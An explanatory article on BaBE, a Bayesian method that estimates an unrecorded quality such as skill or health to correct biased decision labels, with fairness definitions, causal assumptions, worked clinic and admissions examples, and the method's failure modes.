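# BaBE (Bayesian Bias Elimination): estimating a hidden explanatory variable to separate discrimination from justified group differences

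## The problem: a fair decision needs a quality that nobody recorded

BaBE (Bayesian Bias Elimination) is a method for correcting a data set before training a decision-making model on it. It is meant for decisions that should depend on a personal quality, such as skill or health, when the data contain only a stand-in for that quality that is too high or too low for one group. The user supplies an estimate, made elsewhere, of how group membership distorts the stand-in. The algorithm uses that estimate to work out how the quality probably varies within each group, and the user then rewrites the recorded decisions to match.

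Three computer scientists working in France and Italy devised the method. Binkytė, Gorla and Palamidessi (2023) posted it on arXiv in July 2023 as *BaBE: Enhancing Fairness via Estimation of Latent Explaining Variables*. A latent variable is one that matters to the model but does not appear in the data. Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi (2024) dropped "Latent" from the title when they published the paper in June 2024 at FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Both versions contain the same algorithm, but their experiments differ. The 2023 version uses records of medical spending as its real-world test, and the FAccT version uses a national health survey.

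### Two running cases

Binkyte and colleagues explain the problem through two American examples, one of which is college admission. Colleges use the SAT, a standardised test, as a sign of an applicant's skill, but the score also reflects other things. Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2020) found that black students are less likely than white students to take on the cost of retaking the test, and a retake usually raises the score. Hannon (2012) reported that girls score about 30 points below boys on average, although they get better grades at school, and attributed the gap to stress and test anxiety.

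The other example is medical care, where many American health systems use prediction algorithms to find patients who need extra help. The algorithms rely on past spending because insurance claims record it. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) showed that black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same prediction score. Black patients spent less on care for a given state of health, partly because they had less money and partly because they had less trust in a white-dominated medical system.

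In the medical case, Black patients in the United States are also in worse health on average, for socio-economic reasons. The two groups therefore differ both in health and in how much is spent at a given level of health. The first difference raises spending on Black patients, and the second lowers it. A correction that removed every difference between the groups would also remove the real difference in health.

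S is the sensitive attribute, the group membership that should not distort a decision, which BaBE treats as binary (0 or 1). E is the explanatory variable, the quality on which a fair decision should rest, here true skill or true health. Z is the proxy recorded in place of E, here the test score or the spending. Both E and S influence Z. BaBE is meant to work whether or not E and S are related.

The biased decision, Y_Z, is the one an institution makes by applying a threshold to the proxy. The true decision, Y_E, is the one it would make if it could observe the explanatory variable and apply a threshold to that instead.

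### Three notions of fairness

Write Ŷ for the decision under examination, with Ŷ = 1 for a positive one such as admission. (In the BaBE papers Ŷ is the label that the correction writes into the data, and not the output of a model that somebody trains afterwards.)

Statistical parity holds when both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1] = P[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0]

Conditional statistical parity allows the overall rates to differ but compares like with like. People with the same value of E must receive positive decisions at the same rate in both groups:

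P[Ŷ = 1 | S = 1, E = e] = P[Ŷ = 1 | S = 0, E = e], for every value e

Equal opportunity looks only at the people who truly qualify, and requires that they succeed at the same rate in both groups:

P[Ŷ = 1 | Y_E = 1, S = 1] = P[Ŷ = 1 | Y_E = 1, S = 0]

Real data almost never satisfy any of these notions exactly, so researchers measure the gap, which for each notion is the left side minus the right side. The three gaps are called the statistical parity difference (SPD), the conditional statistical parity difference (CSPD) and the equal opportunity difference (EOD). Zero means parity, and a positive number means that group 1 does better. CSPD is a list of numbers, one for each value of E. In the 2023 version, Binkytė and colleagues also define an average of these numbers, weighted by how common each value of E is. The average can hide gaps, because one in favour of group 1 at one value of E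 can cancel one in favour of group 0 at another.

### Where equal rates go wrong

An invented clinic shows how the notions of fairness differ. It has 100 patients in each group. Every patient has an illness of severity 1, 2 or 3, and those at 2 or above qualify for a care programme. In group 1, a patient's spending band equals the severity of the illness. In group 0, where people have less money for doctors, the spending band is one below the severity.

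| Severity (E) | Patients in group 0 | Their spending band (Z) | Patients in group 1 | Their spending band (Z) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 3 |

Sixty patients in group 0 and thirty in group 1 qualify. Suppose the clinic sees only spending and admits everyone in band 2 or above. It then admits thirty people from each group, so SPD is zero and an auditor who checks only the rates will find nothing wrong. Yet the clinic rejects all thirty group 0 patients at severity 2 and admits all twenty group 1 patients at the same severity. The rates match only because group 0's worse health and lower spending happen to offset each other.

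Statistical parity would still misallocate places if the clinic knew everyone's severity. Suppose the clinic has 90 places and gives 45 to each group, sickest first. Only 30 patients in group 1 qualify, so 15 of that group's places go to people who do not need them, while 15 patients in group 0 who need a place go without.

| Rule | Admitted, group 0 | Admitted, group 1 | SPD | CSPD at severity 1, 2, 3 | EOD |
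| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending band 2 or above | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| 45 places per group, sickest first | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0.21, 0.50, 0 | 0.25 |
| Severity 2 or above | 60 | 30 | −0.30 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The only rule that treats equally sick people equally is the one that fails statistical parity.

Comparing patients with the same spending, which the clinic does record, can't show whether its rule is fair. The clinic admits all patients in bands 2 and 3 and none in bands 0 and 1, whichever group they belong to, so parity conditional on spending (Z) holds. It would hold for any rule that uses only Z, so it can't be used to test such a rule. A fair comparison needs patients of equal severity, but patients in band 1 have severity 1 in group 1 and severity 2 in group 0.

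Some proxies can legitimately serve as explanations. Binkyte and colleagues contrast their cases with the well-known Berkeley admissions case, where the university seemed to disfavour women because women applied more often to the more selective programmes. If one accepts choice of programme as a legitimate reason for a lower admission rate, it can be used directly as E, since it is recorded in the data, whereas a test score that depends on who can afford to retake the test cannot.

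A decision can satisfy conditional statistical parity and still violate equal opportunity, although Binkyte and colleagues regard equal opportunity as a relaxation of conditional statistical parity, something to aim for when the stricter notion is out of reach. Suppose the clinic admits half of the severity 2 patients and all of the severity 3 patients in both groups. CSPD is then zero at every severity, but the clinic admits 75% of the qualifying patients in group 0 and 67% in group 1, because a larger share of group 0's qualifying patients have severity 3. EOD is about −0.08. A decision that always agrees with Y_E satisfies both criteria, since it admits everyone who qualifies and nobody else in either group.

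### Two earlier corrections

The BaBE papers compare the method with two older ones, both built around statistical parity.

*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) introduced the disparate impact remover. In American law, a selection process has disparate impact if it looks neutral but has widely different outcomes for different groups. The paper adopts the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb that there is disparate impact if the protected group's success rate is no more than 80% of the majority's. The remover alters the data until nobody can predict group membership from them. It ranks the proxy values within each group, then replaces the values at each rank with their median across the groups. Both groups then have the same distribution, and people keep their order within their own group. The remover doesn't change the recorded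 decisions.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with made-up SAT scores. Women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, and after the repair both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 hold the same rank in their groups, so both receive 625. This is the right result if men and women are equally skilled and the whole gap comes from the test. If part of the gap reflects a real difference in skill, the repair erases that part too. A full repair has no effect in the invented clinic, where the top thirty in each group still land in band 2 or above and the thirty sick patients in group 0 are still left out.

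The method also has a setting for partial repair, λ, which runs from 0 (no repair) to 1 (full repair). Binkyte and colleagues instead describe λ as the minimum allowed ratio between the two groups' success rates and set it to 0.8, which would make it the 80% rule. But they used the implementation in AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, whose documentation defines λ as the amount of repair, as Feldman and colleagues do. If 0.8 went into that setting, the comparison method did only four fifths of the full repair. In the SAT example, with the version of partial repair that moves each score a fixed fraction of the way to the median, the man would receive 600 and the woman 650, still a gap of 50 points.

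The other comparison method uses techniques closer to BaBE's. Calders and Verwer (2010), in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, modify the naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats a person's features as independent of one another once the class is known. They propose three ways to make its output independent of the sensitive attribute. The first adjusts the probability of a positive decision, and the second trains a separate model for each group and balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased label, the decision each person would have received without discrimination. It fits the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), an iterative procedure for finding the most likely parameter values when some variables are unobserved.

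BaBE also uses EM, so the difference is in the inputs. The data alone can't determine a hidden variable, so the method needs some information or assumption from outside the data. Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck explain this in *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* for their own model, which has a hidden fair label. Without some restriction on how the recorded label, the hidden label and the features relate, many different models fit the same data equally well, including one in which the hidden label is always positive and therefore gives no information about anyone.

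Calders and Verwer infer the fair label by making assumptions. Their model assumes that the fair label is independent of S, which is statistical parity, and that the total share of positive decisions stays the same. As Binkyte and colleagues describe the method, these constraints determine what the bias must have been, and EM then finds the fair labels. They call this a sort of self-fulfilling prophecy, because the procedure finds equal groups after assuming them. The naive Bayes assumption about features is a further weakness. Choi and colleagues point out that a guarantee of parity is only as good as the model behind it. Their toy classifier has an average score of 0.65 in one group and 0.52 in the other, but appears to average 0.55 in both if one wrongly models the feature as evenly split and unrelated to the group.

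### What BaBE changes

BaBE drops the assumption that E is independent of S. The distribution of skill or health may be the same across groups or differ, and the algorithm estimates it separately for each group. Binkyte and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody had used EM for fairness without this assumption before.

BaBE instead requires knowledge of the bias mechanism, P[Z | E, S], which is the probability of each value of the proxy Z given the true quality E and the group S. In the invented clinic, spending equals severity in group 1 and is one band lower than severity in group 0. Knowing this, the clinic can infer that a group 0 patient in spending band 1 has severity 2, and correct the decision. Real mechanisms are noisier, and a single proxy value will usually be compatible with several values of E. I think this is a trade-off, since BaBE replaces an assumption about the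 groups with a measurement that somebody has to make.

Finally, Binkyte and colleagues measure accuracy against Y_E, whereas Calders and Verwer try to stay accurate with respect to the recorded labels. This makes a large difference when the recorded labels are biased. In the clinic, the rule that admits on severity disagrees with the recorded decisions for 30 of the 200 patients, so it would score 85% against the record, while the biased rule would score 100%. However, Y_E is available only where somebody has measured E, so a user can't compute this accuracy on the data that need correcting.

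A user of the method therefore has to start by checking that the assumptions about S, E and Z fit the case. The user then obtains the bias mechanism from data or studies in which E was recorded, estimates how E varies within each group of the uncorrected data, and relabels each person's decision. The last step is to evaluate the results, which requires at least some people whose true E is known.

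## Before using it: the causal assumptions and where the bias mechanism comes from

BaBE rests on causal assumptions, and the user has to decide whether they fit the case. The method has four other requirements. E must be a legitimate basis for the decision. The user must know the bias mechanism, P[Z | E, S]. That mechanism must be the same in the source data, which include E, as in the target data, which don't. The target data must include S, and the user must have a legal right to use S.

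### The causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. BaBE's graph has arrows from group membership (S) and true quality (E) to the test score or spending (Z), and from Z to the biased decision (Y_Z). Binkyte and colleagues draw the link between S and E as a dashed line because it may not exist.

Two routes can therefore lead from S to the decision. The first is S → Z → Y_Z, in which group 0 patients spend less than equally sick group 1 patients, so the clinic overlooks them. The second, S → E → Z → Y_Z, exists only where group membership affects health. BaBE aims to close the first route, without changing the effect of S on E, by basing the decision on an estimate of E instead of on Z.

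The 2023 version of the paper calls Z a collider, while the FAccT version calls E a mediator. Both labels are correct. Z is a collider because the arrows from S and E both point to it. E is a mediator because S influences Z through it, along the route S → E → Z. If S has no effect on E, then E is not a mediator, but Z is still a collider.

Two causes of a collider become related among people who share the same value of it, even if the causes are unrelated in the population. If the two groups in the invented clinic were equally sick, group 0 patients in spending band 1 would still have severity 2 and group 1 patients severity 1, because group 0 spends less. This is why BaBE estimates E from Z and S together. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) describes how data collection can produce the same effect. In its example,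 an investigator uses labour union records to test whether employers discriminate by political belief. Liberals are more likely to join a union, and so are people who get hired. The records therefore contain too few conservatives who were turned down, and employers seem to favour conservatives even if they ignore politics.

A mediator's influence may or may not be acceptable. Choice of department was a mediator at Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Within each department, the rates were about the same. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020; published in a journal in 2024 as *When causality meets fairness*) examines nineteen causal definitions of fairness, many of which depend on sorting mediators into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In one of its examples, gender affects both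 education and hobbies, and an employer considers both. The survey treats education as an explaining variable, so it counts a gap that arises through education as fair. A mechanical hobby mainly reveals that the applicant is a man, so the survey calls it a proxy, meaning an attribute whose use can't be justified. BaBE's Z is a proxy in a different sense: it is an imperfect measurement of E.

The survey also measures the unfair part with the path-specific effect, which is the change in the probability of a positive decision when S changes along chosen routes and stays fixed along all others. In the survey's made-up data on twelve applicants, being a woman lowers the probability of being hired by one twelfth through the direct and hobby routes combined.

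Z lies on both routes, which creates a difficulty for BaBE. Using Z in a decision keeps the unfair influence, but ignoring it discards the only information about E. Under a rule from Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua's legal analysis, a route is justifiable if at least one mediator on it is an explaining variable. By that rule, S → E → Z → Y_Z is acceptable and S → Z → Y_Z is not, which matches BaBE's aim.

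### Where the graph comes from

Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi took their graph from background knowledge. The alternative is causal discovery, which uses an algorithm to infer the arrows from correlations in the data. In *Causal Discovery for Fairness*, Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues (2023) reviewed the main algorithms and showed that they can produce different graphs, and that even slight differences can change the conclusion about discrimination. Another problem for BaBE is that the target data don't include E, so an algorithm could infer E's arrows only from the source data.

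The legal analysis recommends running a discovery algorithm first and then asking experts in the field to correct the graph and sort the mediators. That seems sensible, because an expert would probably notice the most likely mistake in the medical case, which is leaving out an arrow from Z to E. Spending buys care, and care improves health, so there may be such an arrow. P[Z | E, S] would then mix the effect of illness on spending with the effect of spending on illness, and there would be little reason to expect it to stay the same in another population.

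Health records are sensitive, and protecting their privacy can also make causal graphs harder to discover. In *Causal Discovery Under Local Privacy*, Binkyte, Pinzón and colleagues (2023) tested nine discovery algorithms on data with the kind of random noise that people can add to their own records before sharing them. One type of noise, randomised response, sometimes replaces the true value with another, with every other value equally likely. Geometric noise favours values close to the true one. When both types gave an attacker the same chance of guessing the true value, geometric noise damaged the graphs less. On a data set of 902 records with eleven variables, the algorithms did almost as well with geometric noise as without it.

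This result concerns the arrows in the causal graph, but BaBE also needs the probabilities. Binkyte, Pinzón and colleagues left the question of how noise affects those probabilities to future work. An algorithm might still find the arrow from S to Z in noisy data even though the noise distorts P[Z | E, S]. Privacy noise has the advantage that whoever adds it knows exactly how likely each value is to be changed, whereas nobody knows the equivalent probabilities for the effect of poverty on medical spending. For example, with ten spending bands and a privacy parameter ε of 2, randomised response reports the true band with probability e²/(9 + e²), or about 0.45, and each wrong band with probability of about 0.06.

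### Gaps that come from past injustice

The main objection to BaBE is that a gap in E may itself be unjust. Suppose applicants in group 0 are less skilled on average because they went to worse schools. BaBE would correct their scores for the retakes they couldn't afford but keep the remaining gap in skill, so group 0 would still get fewer places. A critic can say the college is passing on the schools' injustice.

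Binkyte and colleagues argue against the usual alternative assumption, that E doesn't depend on S. They associate it with the principle "we are all equal" and point out that it is often false. For example, race or sex can directly affect the likelihood of some genetic illnesses, and in the medical case the two groups differ in health for socio-economic reasons.

I find this convincing for medicine and less so for admissions. Recognising a gap caused by injustice leads a clinic to give the sicker group more care, but it leads a college to give the less skilled group fewer places. Someone could accept that the skill gap is real and still favour equal admission rates to compensate for it. To apply BaBE to that view, the user would have to choose a different E, such as the skill each applicant would have had with equal schooling, and no source data record that.

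Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua discuss a similar case, in which an employer treats a Harvard degree as an explanatory variable between ethnicity and hiring. After long discrimination and poverty, some ethnic groups may have no chance of holding that degree. They advise reconsidering whether the job requires it. The same check is useful for BaBE, because a user may have picked an E narrower than the decision needs.

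Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, concede that causal methods can't settle disputes about fairness, because people may think it unfair to rely on a causal relationship even if it exists. They contrast "we are all equal", which assumes groups are equal, with "what you see is what you get", which accepts gaps in recorded merit. BaBE fits neither view, since it neither trusts the recorded score nor assumes equal groups. The dispute over BaBE is about whether a decision should respect the gap that remains after correction, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every arrow in the causal graph.

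### Why learn P[Z | E, S] and not P[E | Z, S]

To correct a record, BaBE needs P[E | Z, S], the probability of each value of E given the person's proxy value and group. The source data contain all three variables, so a user could estimate this directly and skip the rest of the method. Binkyte and colleagues advise against doing so because P[E | Z, S] depends on how common each value of E is, which varies from place to place.

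The paper's example is a cough. An illness may cause a cough equally often everywhere, while pollution makes the illness more common in some places. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose that 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people cough, and that there are two towns of 1,000 people each.

| | Town with 10% ill | Town with 30% ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill people who cough | 90 | 270 |
| Healthy people who cough | 90 | 70 |
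| Probability that a person who coughs is ill | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A doctor who learned in the first town that half the people who cough are ill would be wrong to assume the same in the second. The probabilities of coughing, 0.9 for ill people and 0.1 for healthy people, are the same in both towns. The doctor can use them to work out how common the illness is in the second town without examining anyone. In that town 34% of people cough, which is consistent with those probabilities only if 30% are ill. BaBE makes the same kind of inference for each group, with more values of E and Z.

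Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of when a causal finding from one population holds in another. They use a graph to work out how to adjust the finding and which data to collect in the new setting. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues present BaBE as building on this work. In BaBE, P[E | S] may differ between the two populations, so the user learns it from the target data. For example, Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi mention that the racial gap in health may differ between Europe and the United States. However, P[Z | E, S] has to stay the same. If it does, the results of one expensive study of the mechanism can be used in many places.

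### When the mechanism changes between populations

Binkyte, Gorla and Palamidessi say only that P[Z | E, S] "may be more 'universal'" than P[E | Z, S], and their own examples show how it might not be. Polluted air can also make healthy people cough. If 20% of the healthy people in the second town cough instead of 10%, a cough implies illness with probability 0.66 instead of 0.79. A user who kept the old table would also mistake the extra coughs for extra illness. The same problem could arise in Europe. Where public insurance pays for most care, poorer patients may spend about as much as equally healthy richer ones, in which case a mechanism measured in the United States would correct for a bias that doesn't exist.

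The mechanism can differ between the source and target data even when people behave the same way in both. Suppose a group 0 patient with severity 2 falls in spending band 1 if poor and in band 2 otherwise. If 80% of such patients are poor in the source data and 40% in the target data, then P[Z = 1 | E = 2, S = 0] falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Any unrecorded influence on Z can cause this change if it varies within a group and is more common in one population than the other.

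A philosophical objection to causal graphs of race and gender leads to the same practical worry. Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022) report in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticise graphs that show a social category as one isolated node, because many features together make up such a category. BaBE's arithmetic doesn't require race to be a single cause, since it uses only a table of probabilities. But S in that table stands for money, trust in doctors and whatever else goes with group membership, and this mixture differs between places and between people. The legal analysis gives the example of an employer who discriminates only against women with a certain level of femininity. A bias mechanism for women in general would average over women who face the bias and women who don't, so BaBE would correct too much for some and too little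 for others.

A user can test for these problems by measuring E for a small random sample of the target population and comparing the resulting table with the one from the source data. This costs much less than measuring E for everyone.

### Using group membership

The corrected decision depends on both S and Z, so each group effectively has its own cut-off. In the invented clinic, the corrected rule admits group 0 patients in spending band 1 or above and group 1 patients in band 2 or above.

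Using the sensitive attribute in a decision may be illegal. Makhlouf and colleagues distinguish disparate impact from disparate treatment, a framework that seeks equal treatment by prohibiting such use. A separate cut-off for each group can reduce disparate impact and still count as disparate treatment. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests on the basis of race or sex. The law varies by country and by field, such as medicine, hiring and education, so a user needs legal advice before investing in a study of the mechanism.

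Correcting the labels with S and then training the model without it would undo the whole correction in the clinic. Band 1 contains 30 patients from group 0, whose corrected label is "admit", and 70 from group 1, whose label is "reject". A model that uses only the spending band must treat all 100 the same way, and rejecting them is more accurate. The model would therefore reject everyone in band 1 and admit everyone in bands 2 and 3, which is the biased rule the clinic started with. A model with more information about each patient might do better, but only if that information helps to identify the patient's group or true severity.

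### Measuring the mechanism

Binkyte and colleagues suggest small studies for cases like the SAT. Researchers would examine some applicants in depth to establish their true skill, then record how applicants at each skill level score on the first attempt and after retakes. The main strength of this approach is that the researchers control how they measure E, but they have to estimate a large table of probabilities. In the 2023 medical experiment, E and Z each have ten values, so each group needs ten rows of ten probabilities. Because each row must add up to one, that leaves 180 numbers to estimate across the two groups. A study of 400 people would have 20 per row on average, so the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 would have a standard error of 0.11. Estimates for rare values of E would be much less precise, and a row with nobody in it can't be estimated at all.

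Richer records, where they exist, are a cheaper source for the mechanism. For the medical case, Binkyte and colleagues propose using biomarkers, such as laboratory measurements. Obermeyer and colleagues had these for their patients, but most spending data lack them. Hospital records could also show how often a disease produces a symptom. But the recorded E may have the same bias as Z, because people who avoid doctors spend less and also receive fewer diagnoses. Suppose the clinic's records put the severity of every group 0 patient one step too low. Spending in group 0 is also one step too low, so it would match the recorded severity. The mechanism would then look unbiased, and BaBE would correct nothing.

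An institution might instead follow people up after the decision, for example by using college grades as a measure of skill. Grades measure what the college cares about, but they exist only for students whom some college admitted. This problem would be extreme for the invented clinic, which rejects all group 0 patients with severity 2. Follow-up would give it no data on how much these patients spend, even though the decisions about them most need correcting. The institution could solve this by following up some people who fell below the cut-off, if it is willing to admit them or another institution has their results.

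The table will be uncertain whatever its source, but BaBE treats it as exact. Users can check how much this matters with a sensitivity analysis, repeating the correction with a range of plausible tables to see how much the decisions change. For example, if a study found that five of 50 healthy people cough, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 3% to 22%. In the town where 10% are ill, the probability that a person who coughs is ill would then be between 0.31 and 0.77. A Bayesian measurement model instead assigns each possible table a probability and averages over them, so a small study leads to less confident estimates of E.

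The uncorrected data alone can't reveal the mechanism, just as they can't determine a hidden fair label. Suppose 18% of a town's people cough. The illness rate could be 10%, with the symptom probabilities above, in which case half the people who cough are ill. It could equally be 20%, with 90% of ill people coughing and no healthy people coughing, in which case everyone who coughs is ill. More records of who coughs won't help, because both explanations predict the same 18%, so the user has to examine at least some people to find out which is right. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which expresses assumptions about bias as a probabilistic program, notes the same problem for anyone who tries to learn the bias and the classifier together.

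## Running the method: from proxy scores to corrected decisions

Once the user has the bias mechanism, P[Z | E, S], BaBE can estimate P[E | S] from the target data and then estimate each person's E from their proxy value.

### The algorithm

For each group, the algorithm counts the share of people who have each proxy value z; call this share φ(z). Write θ(e) for the current estimate of P[E = e | S = s]. At the start every value of E is equally likely, so with ten values each θ(e) is 0.1. The algorithm then repeats one update:

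new θ(e) = Σ_z φ(z) × ( P[Z = z | E = e, S = s] × θ(e) ) / ( Σ_e′ P[Z = z | E = e′, S = s] × θ(e′) )

The part after φ(z) is Bayes' theorem. It gives the probability that a person with proxy value z has quality e, if the current estimate is right. The update averages this probability over everyone in the group. The algorithm stops when every θ(e) changes by less than a tolerance γ. The starting distribution must give every value of E a nonzero probability, because each update multiplies by θ(e) and a value that starts at zero would stay there.

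If E were known, the maximum likelihood estimate of P[E | S] would be the share of people in group S at each value of E. Since E is unknown, each update splits every person into fractions across the values of E, such as 0.8 at one value and 0.2 at another, and calculates the shares from these fractions.

An update can never make the observed data less likely. ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2019), in *Full Convergence of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, give the standard argument, which splits the log-likelihood of the proxy values into two parts. The first is the expected log-likelihood of the completed data, with the missing values of E filled in as fractions using the current estimate. The update picks the distribution that maximizes this part. The second measures the mismatch between the current fractions and those that a new distribution would imply. It is smallest when the new distribution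 equals the current one, so the update can't lower it either.

When the updates end, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each value of E for each proxy value and group:

P[E = e | Z = z, S = s] = P[Z = z | E = e, S = s] × θ(e) / P[Z = z | S = s]

Binkyte and colleagues offer two ways to turn these probabilities into labels. Let τ be the lowest value of E that qualifies.

- Method 1 is for cases where the distribution of E has a single peak with a probability of 0.5 or more. It takes the peak as the person's estimated E and gives a positive label if that is at least τ.
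- Method 2 is for cases where no value dominates. It adds up the probabilities below τ and those at or above τ, and gives a positive label if the second total is larger.

The two methods give the same labels wherever Method 1 applies, except in an exact tie. If one value of E has more than half the probability, the side of the threshold containing that value does too. Method 1 therefore provides an estimate of E but doesn't improve the decisions.

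### A worked example

An invented example shows the arithmetic for a college where skill (E) and test score (Z) both run from 1 to 3 and applicants with skill 3 qualify. In group 1, the test score always equals skill. In group 0, applicants with skill 2 or 3 score one point below their skill with probability 0.8, and applicants with skill 1 always score 1. As a result, 54% of group 0 applicants score 1, 38% score 2 and 8% score 3.

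Under the uniform starting distribution, a score of 1 comes from skill 2 with probability 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and a score of 2 comes from skill 2 with probability 0.2. The first update for skill 2 is therefore 0.54 × 0.44 + 0.38 × 0.2, or about 0.316.

| Estimate for group 0 | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Log-likelihood per applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.90996 |
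| First update | 0.300 | 0.316 | 0.384 | −0.90282 |
| Second update | 0.293 | 0.312 | 0.395 | −0.90250 |
| Limit | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | −0.90248 |

The limit reproduces the observed scores exactly. For example, everyone with skill 1 and 80% of those with skill 2 score 1, which makes 0.30 + 0.24 = 54%. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities:

| Score in group 0 | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Decision on the raw score | Corrected decision |
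| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.84 | Reject | Accept |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Accept | Accept |

Before the correction, the college accepted all qualified applicants in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0. It now accepts all of them in both groups, so EOD falls from 0.8 to 0. The share of correct decisions in group 0 rises from 68% to 94%.

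Conditional statistical parity still fails at skill 2. The college accepts the 20% of group 0's skill 2 applicants who scored 2, but no skill 2 applicants from group 1. It can't reject those it accepts from group 0 without also rejecting the qualified applicants who scored 2, because it can't distinguish them using the data.

The example also shows a problem with the stopping rule. Binkyte and colleagues describe γ as the allowed error in the estimate, but γ limits only the size of the last update. With γ = 0.001, the algorithm would stop after four updates at (0.291, 0.311, 0.398), where the share at skill 2 is still wrong by 0.011. Each later update closes only about 0.4% of the remaining gap, so getting within 0.001 would take more than 500 of them. The error doesn't affect any decision here, but it could if a probability were close to 0.5.

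In *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update*, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi (2025) found that the number of updates also depends heavily on the starting point. In one test, the same algorithm stopped after 10 updates when it started from the true distribution and after 296 when it started far from it. They conclude that a fixed cap on the number of updates isn't a dependable stopping rule. A user can check the result by tightening the tolerance and trying several starting points.

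### How the correction can fail

Assuming the wrong bias mechanism can undo the whole correction. Suppose the college believes that group 0 applicants lose a point with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. The estimate becomes (0.15, 0.65, 0.20), and the estimated probability that an applicant with a score of 2 has skill 3 is only 0.32. The college rejects those applicants again, and EOD returns to 0.8. As in the cough example, the college can't detect the error from the target data, because the wrong estimate also reproduces the scores exactly. In this example, the decision changes when the assumed probability falls below about 0.70.

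Sampling error can distort the estimate even when the mechanism is right. If 55%, 38% and 7% of applicants scored 1, 2 and 3, the estimate would be (0.15, 0.50, 0.35). Moving one applicant in a hundred from a score of 3 to a score of 1 has raised the estimated share at skill 2 by 20 percentage points. Only a fifth of skill 3 applicants score 3, so each missing score of 3 removes five people from the estimate for skill 3. Those five would have accounted for four scores of 2. The algorithm instead attributes these four scores to skill 2 applicants, only a fifth of whom score 2, so it adds twenty people at skill 2.

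To estimate the share at skill 2 with a standard error of 0.05, the college would need about 16,600 group 0 applicants, compared with 84 if it could observe skill directly. The decisions are less sensitive to error than the estimated distribution, because an applicant with a score of 2 still has skill 3 with probability 0.74 and the college still accepts them.

The correction can also fail even when the mechanism and the estimate are exactly right. Suppose a test has two results, pass and fail, and half of each group qualifies.

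| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 60% | 90% |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 10% | 20% |
| Probability that someone who passes is qualified | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probability that someone who fails is qualified | 0.31 | 0.11 |

BaBE recovers the even split in both groups. However, people who pass are still likely to be qualified, and those who fail are still unlikely to be, so no decision changes and EOD stays at 0.3. The test is less informative about group 0, and both methods must either accept or reject everyone with the same group and proxy value.

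The college could equalise the rates by accepting a random 75% of the group 0 applicants who failed, which would raise the acceptance rate for the group's qualified applicants to 90%. It would also accept 78% of the group's unqualified applicants, and the share of correct decisions in the group would fall from 75% to 56%. BaBE doesn't make this trade, because Method 2's rule minimises the expected number of wrong labels without comparing the groups, although Binkyte and colleagues present the method as a way to aim at equal opportunity.

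The same failure appears in the three-level example if skill 2 is enough to qualify. An applicant in group 0 with a score of 1 then has a 0.44 probability of being qualified, so the college keeps rejecting such applicants and EOD stays at 0.34. Whether BaBE helps can therefore depend on the threshold as well as the mechanism.

### When several distributions fit the data

BaBE's update comes from privacy research, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms* (Agrawal and Aggarwal, 2001) proposed it for recovering the distribution of a sensitive attribute from records to which noise had been deliberately added. The true attribute corresponds to E, the noisy record to Z, and the known noise probabilities to the bias mechanism. R. Agrawal, Srikant and Thomas later named the procedure the iterative Bayesian update (IBU).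 BaBE runs it once per group.

Agrawal and Aggarwal claimed that there is always a single maximum likelihood estimate and that it approaches the true distribution as the data grow. In their 2019 paper, ElSalamouny and Palamidessi refuted both claims with this mechanism:

| True value | Reported as 1 | Reported as 2 | Reported as 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
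| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The middle row is the average of the other two, so a group made up entirely of 2s produces the same reports as a group split evenly between 1s and 3s. If all reports are equally common, every distribution with equal shares at 1 and 3 fits perfectly, and IBU stays at whichever one it starts from.

BaBE would return the uniform distribution because it started there. If only people with a hidden value of 3 qualify, a person with a score of 3 has a probability of exactly 0.5 of qualifying, so Method 1 accepts them and Method 2 rejects them. The probability would be 0.75 with the even split between 1 and 3, and zero if everyone had a hidden value of 2.

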